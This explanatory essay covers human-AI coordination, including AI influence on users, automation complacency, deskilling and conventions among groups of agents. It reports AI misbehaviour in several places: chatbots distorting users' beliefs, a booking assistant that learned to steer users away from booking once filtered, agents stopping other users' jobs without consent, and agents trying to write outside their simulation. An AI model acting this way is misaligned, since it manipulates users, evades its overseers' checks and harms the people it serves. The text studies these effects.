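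Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-ups than average. Users gave much lower ratings when they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, for example after sending a message it had drafted. The researchers also tested a model of the kind that scores replies during training. Selecting replies by its scores did not much change the share that could distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions. So this kind of training wouldn't necessarily cause the problem, but it couldn't be relied on to prevent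 it.

The incentive and the targeting also apply to partners who don't talk. An agent that estimates how readily each person gives in could push only the accommodating ones. The methods carry over less easily, because a kitchen robot can't flatter anyone or lie about a booking. When it blocks somebody's way, they notice at once and probably dislike it, whereas the chatbots' users often liked what was happening.

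*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) is closer to the wordless case. In its fourth study, people chose over five rounds between taking one box and taking two, where taking only one meant giving up a guaranteed reward. An AI had supposedly predicted their choice. When it always predicted "both", fewer and fewer of the 101 participants took one box (p < 0.001), which made the AI look more accurate. People may have learned that the box without the guaranteed reward stayed empty. But the same thing can happen in a kitchen. If a robot always cooks because it expects the person to plate, the person may well end up plating, and the robot's forecast will look correct even though nobody rewarded the robot for influencing them.

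### Ordinary teamwork or manipulation?

People often lead each other into better routines. A cook who slides a plate towards a colleague is influencing them, and few would object. The table-carrying robot similarly pushed people towards a better way of turning the table. Passive agents influence people too. People learned to stay out of the way of self-play agents that never tried to steer them.

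The main objection is that the person hasn't agreed to the new routine and may not notice it forming. According to Sharma and colleagues, changing somebody's behaviour disempowers them only if it leaves them with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that go against their values. By this definition, the soup robot disempowers the person, because they would rather cook. Blocking the onions is a less clear case. Someone who knew that tomatoes counted double would probably have chosen them anyway, but the agent got them to do it without correcting their mistaken idea of the goal. One sentence of explanation from the experimenter would have had the same effect and would have let them disagree.

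I think how the AI steers a person matters too. Putting a plate on the counter adds an option the person can ignore without consequence, whereas blocking their path takes an option away until they comply.

Both judgements depend on knowing what the person wants. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" because an agent can coach people who lack information, but can also lead them astray if its own objective is wrong. An agent that only maximizes the number of soups cannot tell whether it is coaching people or leading them astray.

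### Would limits work?

One proposal is to penalise the robot for influencing the person. In the soup game, the designer could subtract an amount c from the robot's score for every round in which the person does something they otherwise wouldn't have. If the person holds out for four rounds, the robot gains 18 soups by insisting and is penalised in 26 rounds, so insisting stops being worthwhile when c is above 18/26, or about 0.69. If the person gives in after one round, the robot gains 27 soups and is penalised in 29 rounds, so c has to exceed 0.93. A penalty set for the average person would therefore be too small to stop the robot from insisting with the people who give in fastest.

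Setting c to 1 would protect everyone in this game, but it would stop the robot from leading a person who would love to give up cooking. The designer also has to decide what "otherwise" means. The person has changed if the baseline is how they would act with a robot that always plates, but if the baseline is a robot that always cooks, they haven't changed and there is no penalty.

In chatbot experiments, Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in simulated therapy. Han and colleagues had more success with a weaker reward for hearts. Hearts still rose by almost 10%, and helpfulness fell by only 4%. The model no longer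 said goodbye over and over, although "bye" still appeared in 2% of replies.

None of these studies tested the other two proposals, making influence visible and making it easy to refuse, but the soup game suggests that visibility helps only if the person can also refuse. Suppose the robot announces that it will cook from now on, whatever the person does. The person can get 1 a round by plating or nothing by holding out, so they give in at once. The announcement makes the robot's influence visible, but it also works as a threat, and the robot earns 90 instead of 78.

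Suppose the person can refuse after the first failed round by pressing a button that makes the robot plate. If the refusal is permanent, the person gets 58 of their original 60. If the robot tries again every second round, they get 30, about the same as if they had given in immediately. A refusal therefore has to last until the person chooses to reopen the question. The designer also has to be careful about training the robot with the button in place, because the robot may learn to steer people in ways that don't prompt them to press it, much as the booking assistant got around its filter.

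A robot that proposes a change and accepts the person's answer is negotiating, and if the person says yes, the two have an agreed plan. If the person has no way to answer with words or a button, they can refuse only by carrying on as before. The robot then can't easily tell whether the person refused or didn't notice the proposal.

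## What happens when a learned habit of relying on the AI stops fitting?

An AI can change a person's habits even when it gains nothing by doing so. Someone who has worked with a reliable assistant for months learns where it makes mistakes, keeps checking there, and stops checking everywhere else. Automation complacency means monitoring an automatic system too little because it has worked well so far.

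Checking an AI's answers less often is sensible up to a point. Suppose checking an answer takes a minute and an uncaught error wastes an hour. Checking then saves time only if the AI is wrong more than once in 60 answers. If it is wrong once in 200, the person is right not to check. If the rate later rises to one in 20, they should check every answer, but they may not notice the rise because they are no longer checking.

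The AI's error rate can rise because the AI or its surroundings change. Even if the rate stays the same, people who no longer practise the task may lose the ability to catch errors.

### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. By convention, drivers treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and whoever arrived first goes first. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis with the same rule. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

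But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before they went. As the outage went on, requests came in faster than the assistants could answer, and cars waited at intersections for a reply.

A queue like this can build up quite suddenly. Suppose 20 assistants each need a minute per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour it holds 300 cars, and a new request waits 15 minutes. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early on as a precaution, and they had worked during smaller outages, which presumably never caused a long queue.

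The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports 1,593 stoppages, based on Waymo's data for the state regulator. Waymo told the site that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. Some accounts confuse stoppages with cars and report 1,500 stalled cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes the stoppages as lasting two minutes or more.

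At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing in March 2026. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline for first responders spent 53 minutes on hold.

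Human drivers had trouble too. Police had to direct traffic at some intersections, and the city advised people to stay home. But each driver at a four-way stop could decide alone, while hundreds of the company's cars were waiting for the same small group of people. Stopping when unsure is a safe fallback for one car, but the cars' habit of doing so depended on somebody always being free to answer. One city supervisor told KQED that the company's support was "adequate for the day-to-day".

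It's hard for outsiders to judge how close the system is to another overload. KQED reports a total of 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulator's conference in January, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. In March it still wouldn't disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity.

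Waymo has since given its cars information about outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This removes a human check, which seems reasonable here because the rule for a dark signal is well known and the cars had already followed it thousands of times. But the update only covers dark signals. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around the city's fireworks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that several cars had caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Neither incident tests the fix for dark signals, but a company that repairs each failure after it happens will still be unprepared for the next unfamiliar one.

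### A more accurate AI and a worse team

An update to the AI may be harder to notice than a power cut, and it can do harm even if it makes the AI better. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns to trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

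To put numbers on this, suppose there are 1,000 patients, 400 of them elderly. The doctor accepts the AI's prediction for the elderly and judges the rest herself, always correctly:

| | AI's errors, elderly | AI's errors, others | AI's errors, total | Errors the doctor misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| New version | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The AI makes fewer than half as many errors as before, but the team goes from none to 20.

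Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of change with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right)/(cases the old version gets right).

In the example, the old version was right about 950 patients, and the new one is still right about 930 of them, so C = 930/950, or about 0.98. This score is high even though the update caused all of the team's errors. C counts all cases equally, but the doctor's habit makes some matter much more than others. For elderly patients alone, the fraction is 380/400, or 0.95. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility with a particular user, which requires the new version to make no new errors on the cases where that user trusts the AI.

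In a web game that tested the idea, paid workers sorted 150 objects as defective or not defective with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. The AI's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn from the feedback after each object. For example, it might always be wrong about blue squares.

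Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so that the AI might now be wrong only about small blue squares, for example. These teams did better. For other workers, the update introduced a new kind of error, and they scored lower than workers whose AI had stayed at 80%.

The payoffs explain why. A worker who knows exactly when the AI is wrong averages 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents an object before the update and 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents after it. A worker who doesn't know where the new errors are can accept everything, which averages 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. The update therefore earns a worker who knows the pattern at most 0.2 cents more per object, but losing track of the pattern can cost ten times as much. Workers did relearn the pattern, but they got immediate feedback, whereas the doctor has to wait weeks to find out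 whether a patient comes back.

Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for three tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. The compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. With a score of 0.40, the new version can be right more often than the old one only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. Bansal and colleagues instead measured performance by how well each version ranked cases by risk, so some of the "better" versions may have given fewer correct answers. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a bigger change than most updates.

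The remedy they propose is to add a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · (ordinary loss on examples the old version got right).

With λ = 1, a mistake on one of those examples counts double. In tests, developers could make the new version much more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could greatly reduce accuracy. An alternative penalty trained the new version to imitate the old one, including its mistakes.

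The same measure would be useful when a language model changes, because overall scores are a poor guide to compatibility. Suppose the old model solves 700 of 1,000 test tasks and the new one solves 800. The new model could fail on anywhere from none to 200 of the 700 tasks the old one solved, so C could be anywhere between 0.71 and 1.

How people react to a new model is also uncertain, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Between autumn 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic thinks users' growing trust is one likely reason. If so, people carry the trust they built with one model over to the next. The data don't show whether the new models made mistakes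 in new places.

### Losing the skill to do without it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who get used to this software find less without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes their study as the only one it found with direct evidence on loss of skill.

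The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors weren't assigned at random to use AI, so the season or a different mix of patients might explain some of the drop. The drop could also reflect attention more than skill, because a doctor who uses the software most days may get into the habit of waiting for its marker.

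A later trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. These are the shares in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With AI | After |
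|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's change from before to after was significant. But the interval for experienced doctors (odds ratio 0.76 to 1.12) allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also didn't help the experienced Norwegians while they had it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case they had no habit to lose. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout, and some did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so practice could have hidden a small loss.

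Learning with the software may even help beginners later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results for trainees who learned with it, but the study included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, such as running a command or editing a file, though they could switch this off. In Anthropic's data from before the default changed, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

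Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so what looks like complacency may not be. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Whether this is a better habit depends on how good the approvals were. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests they were often worth little. Users approved 97% of these requests. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they were willing to object when there was something to think about. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent on a coding task, and at some point one request was replaced with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17%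 early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

By then, clicking "approve" had become a habit. Someone who gives up 50 such clicks and uses the time to read the plan and test the result loses very little protection and may gain a lot. The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing the requests with an automatic check, which it made the default for new sessions on several of its plans that August. But the drop within a session is what one would expect if people stop reading the requests.

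Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives another reason to think that delegating more can be a skill. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from users who knew the subject well, compared with five for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a confirmed success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. But Claude rated the users' expertise, partly by whether they corrected it, so it may have given higher ratings to people whose sessions were going well.

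None of this shows that interruptions catch the dangerous actions. About a third of the interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And software work is unusually easy to supervise this way, since a person can run the tests and undo a bad edit.

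Requiring approval in advance still makes sense for actions that can't be undone, because interrupting an agent doesn't help once it has deleted the only copy of a database. In a broader sample of agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to read each request, but it would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably.

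### What would help?

Developers can announce changes, but a notice helps only if it identifies the kinds of cases the AI has started getting wrong. A doctor who reads that her AI is "now 98% accurate" has a reason to check it less overall, even though she should check it more for elderly patients. To identify the new errors, the developer has to compare the old and new versions case by case, as they would to calculate compatibility. Compatible updates avoid the need for a notice, but they can't help when the surroundings change or when a person's skill fades.

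When conditions change suddenly, the people affected need a quick way to reach someone responsible. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and lets local emergency officials issue electronic orders to keep driverless cars out of an area. A rule like this needs testing under heavy demand. After the July gridlock, San Francisco's mayor cited reports that the manual overrides on Waymo's cars had not worked as designed.

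Regular practice without the AI is the obvious way to preserve a skill, though none of the colonoscopy studies tested it as a remedy. For the less experienced Norwegian doctors, the share of colonoscopies in which they found polyps was 7.6 percentage points higher with the software than before it. If they switched it off for 100 out of every 1,000 patients, they might miss polyps in seven or eight more people. Practising on recordings would avoid this. The software didn't help the experienced doctors, so they could practise on patients without missing more polyps.

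Occasional random checks take little time but are slow to reveal a problem. The assistant from the beginning, for example, goes from one error in 200 answers to one in 20. A person who checks one answer in 20 will go through 400 answers, on average, before catching an error. By then they will have missed about 19 others and lost an hour to each. If they know that something has changed, they can check the next 60 answers in a row in an hour, with a 95% chance of finding at least one error. It is therefore better to save most of the checking for the days after an update, or for unfamiliar conditions, than to spread it evenly.

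That still leaves the changes nobody knows about, including a decline in the person's own attention. A tool could occasionally plant a harmless error, as in the experiment with the dangerous command, and tell the person afterwards whether they caught it. This would test whether they are still reading, which random checks can't do if the AI hardly ever makes a mistake. The planted errors would have to be rare and varied, because someone who learns to recognise them could catch every one and still approve a real error.

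## How do conventions spread when many people and many agents interact?

People who work with an AI also interact with other people and their agents, so a habit that starts in one pair can spread to many others. In Young's model, it spreads because each person responds to a small sample of what others did recently. Researchers who study groups of language models usually start from a related model called the naming game.

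### The naming game

The simplest form of the game comes from *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, which appeared in 2006. A group of simulated agents needs a name for an object, and nobody has one yet. *Complexity Reduction in the Negotiation of New Lexical Conventions* (2018) uses the same basic steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer.
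2. The speaker says a word it has stored for the object, or invents one if it has none.
3. If the hearer doesn't know the word, the attempt fails and the hearer stores the word.
4. If the hearer knows the word, the attempt succeeds and both agents delete all their other words for the object.

With three agents, a run might go like this:

| Meeting | Word | Result | Ann knows | Bob knows | Cat knows |
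|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann speaks to Bob | blip (new) | failure | blip | blip | – |
| Cat speaks to Bob | zorp (new) | failure | blip | blip, zorp | zorp |
| Bob speaks to Ann | blip | success | blip | blip | zorp |
| Ann speaks to Cat | blip | failure | blip | blip | zorp, blip |
| Cat speaks to Bob | blip | success | blip | blip | blip |

In the last meeting, Cat could just as well have said "zorp", and the group would have taken longer to agree. But once everybody knows only "blip", nobody has another word to say, so the name stays. No agent tries to get the whole group to agree. "Zorp" could win in another run.

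### Language models settle on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used language models as the agents. In a typical run, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five rounds but didn't mention a group.

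With each of the four models, groups converged on a single letter, and with three of them they did so within about 15 rounds. This isn't very surprising, because the models follow nearly the same rule as naming-game agents. In a test with only two letters, Q and M, Meta's Llama 3.1 repeated its letter about 99% of the time after a match and switched about 97% of the time after a mismatch.

More surprisingly, groups of Llama 3.1 agents favour the letter M, although the model picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, which is consistent with a fair coin. The bias appears in the third round. If an agent has said M, then Q, and its partner said the other letter both times, the agent goes back to M 85% of the time. If it has said Q, then M, and again failed to match both times, it goes back to Q only 45% of the time. Over the eight most likely histories, the average chance of saying M is 56%.

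Such a small preference matters more in a large group. If each agent independently had a 56% chance of choosing M, M would have a majority about 73% of the time among 25 agents and more than 99.9% of the time among 1,001. Agents that repeat whatever worked would then spread M further. So a developer who tests a single copy may find no preference, even though a large group of copies nearly always ends up with the same letter.

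Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding a committed minority of agents that always say the other letter. The minority needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was a single agent in groups of 48 copies of Llama 3. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q switched to M without any committed agents. Earlier experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%.

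The thresholds for different models aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had only three rounds in memory instead of five, so the old letter dropped out sooner. The models are also at least two years old, and every group consisted of copies of the same model.

### How large a group can agree?

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, picked at random. One at a time, agents see a list of every agent's choice and choose again. They are not rewarded for agreeing or told to agree.

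Let m be the first option's lead as a share of the group, so m = 0.2 if the split is 60 to 40. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the majority attracts the agent. With β = 1 and a 60 to 40 split, the next agent picks the more popular option 60% of the time, so the split tends to stay where it is. With β = 3.5, it does so 80% of the time and the majority grows.

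Complete agreement requires a larger β in a larger group. Even if everyone agrees, an agent still deviates with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents then has about N · e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is less than one if

β > (ln N)/2.

That is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, which limits how many agents can agree. The limit was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

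De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group. The comparison is loose because the human figure reflects how many relationships a person can keep up, and an agent can read a list of votes without having a relationship with anyone.

The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*. A news report on it, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), quotes De Marzo's warning that individually aligned agents can settle into "collectively misaligned states" through conformity. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, since neither option was better. An agent with a good reason to prefer one option might resist the majority.

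### Names that agents coin for themselves

Agents with more freedom agree less often. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (December 2026) tracks the new names that 44,845 agents or accounts used in 2,557,395 messages from a public social network, 40 grid worlds and eight simulated towns. Agents coined many names in all three settings, but few caught on. Agents were most likely to adopt a name if they were close to whoever had coined it. In the towns and on the social network, short names were more likely to catch on.

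In a blog post, Baronchelli (2026) describes a simulated world where agents began to call independent reviewers "cold hands". Others picked up the phrase and soon used it without explanation.

In the December study, the names that spread across a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals. After agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of new names appeared. So shared names may also help agents with projects their operators never intended, although the timing alone doesn't show that the names helped.

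Popular names don't always take over. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) looks at agents that had to choose usernames on a public wiki. If a fifth of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. This resembles a majority force of 1, where a popular option keeps the same share on average. Pieces of names therefore came and went. The agents had little to gain from matching each other, which may be why no name took over.

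### Groups that include people

None of these experiments had human players, and there is much less evidence on mixed groups. The best-known experiment comes from *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), in which 4,000 people played in groups of 20. Each player was connected to some of the others and had to pick a colour that none of these neighbours had. In most groups, simple programs took three of the 20 places.

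Groups can get stuck in this game. Suppose four players stand in a line, can choose only red or blue, and have chosen red, blue, blue, red. The middle two clash, but neither gains by changing, because they would then clash with the neighbour on their other side. If the last player now switches to blue for no reason, the third player clashes with both neighbours and changes to red. The line becomes red, blue, red, blue, and nobody clashes.

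Programs that chose at random 10% of the time could provide this kind of disturbance. When they sat in central positions, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6%. But in this game, neighbours have to make different choices. In a corridor where everyone already keeps right, a robot that picks a side at random 10% of the time would only cause collisions.

Agents that behave too similarly can also coordinate poorly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two roads every day. If n of N commuters take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, which is 60 minutes when they split evenly. Trips averaged 64 minutes when the agents received a daily message naming the road that had been less crowded. The researchers then added a warning that many others might switch to that road.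 Nearly all the agents took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road needs 95 minutes and could cut this to 26 by switching while the others stayed put. Still, the groups hadn't recovered after 100 rounds. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't get stuck on one road.

Given the same warning, groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' 80. If each agent had been travelling for a user, that user would have been stuck in traffic.

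People may also change their behaviour just because others might be using AI. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, tested this with a weakest-link game, in which the lowest effort in the group limits what everyone earns. For example, suppose each person earns twice the lowest effort minus their own effort. If everyone puts in 7, each earns 7, and if everyone puts in 1, each earns 1. Nobody gains by changing alone in either case, so a group can get stuck at low effort because its members expect low effort from each other.

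The participants, who couldn't use AI themselves, put in less effort when they knew other group members might. They also thought less effort was appropriate and expected. The share of people who adjusted their effort to that of others stayed about the same, which suggests that people were still willing to coordinate but expected less from the group. If so, the possibility of AI use could push a group into a worse convention even when the AI gives good advice.

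### When everyone sends their own agent

People can also leave the interaction to their agents altogether. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served everybody with teams in which each user had their own. The users were simulated, and they wanted different things from a shared resource. These are the results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome, when the agents in a team could message each other:

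| Shared resource | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Time to merge code before a release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

Many of the agents that shared a computing budget did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet agents took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a better group score can hide harm to individual users.

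Clear shared rules removed much of the problem. In the code release, Opus agents that knew the release manager's order of priority reached about 97% without a leader. At the clinic, standing instructions such as "book before ending the call" raised Opus teams from 71% to 95% and Sonnet teams from 65% to 92%. Both then scored higher than a single agent serving everybody, though the single agent might also have improved with the same instructions.

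Paliskara and colleagues found that the best remedy depended on the task. Some failed group orders succeeded once agents had to read their messages before placing the order. Because the users were simulated, the study couldn't show whether real users would notice a problem and tell their agents to do something else.

### Who chooses the convention?

A company can set a convention for many people without meaning to. Suppose 60% of people in a town keep left, and one company's delivery robots all keep right. If robots make up a share r of a person's encounters, keeping right works with probability

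r + 0.4(1 − r).

This is more than one half when r is above 1/6. So once robots account for more than about 17% of encounters, people do better by keeping right, and each person who switches gives the others more reason to switch. If everyone in the town kept left, robots would have to make up more than half of all encounters before keeping right became the better choice.

The robots act as a committed minority because they keep right whatever people do. Perhaps nobody chose this rule for the town. It could be an accident of training, or a collective bias that didn't show up in tests of a single robot. Once everyone has switched to keeping right, withdrawing the robots won't bring back the old convention.

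An operator could also do this deliberately, because it can change its whole fleet with one update and doesn't have to persuade others as people do. A few large companies could easily control enough robots between them to change a convention. The number needed is uncertain, because none of these studies measured a tipping point in groups that mix people with committed AI agents.

Robots that all follow the same rule are also easier for people to deal with. If half of them keep left and half keep right, a person who can't tell them apart will block every second one. If they all keep right, the person can use one habit with every robot. Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws have the same advantage. People have to adjust least if the robots adopt the rule that most people in the town already follow, which here is keeping left.

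A common rule can lead agents to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide up limited capacity, and a perfect result was eight completed jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs with no numbers in their prompts, 5.12 when all nine agents got the same number, and 7.25 when each agent got a different number. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition, so different numbers help only if the agents respond to them.
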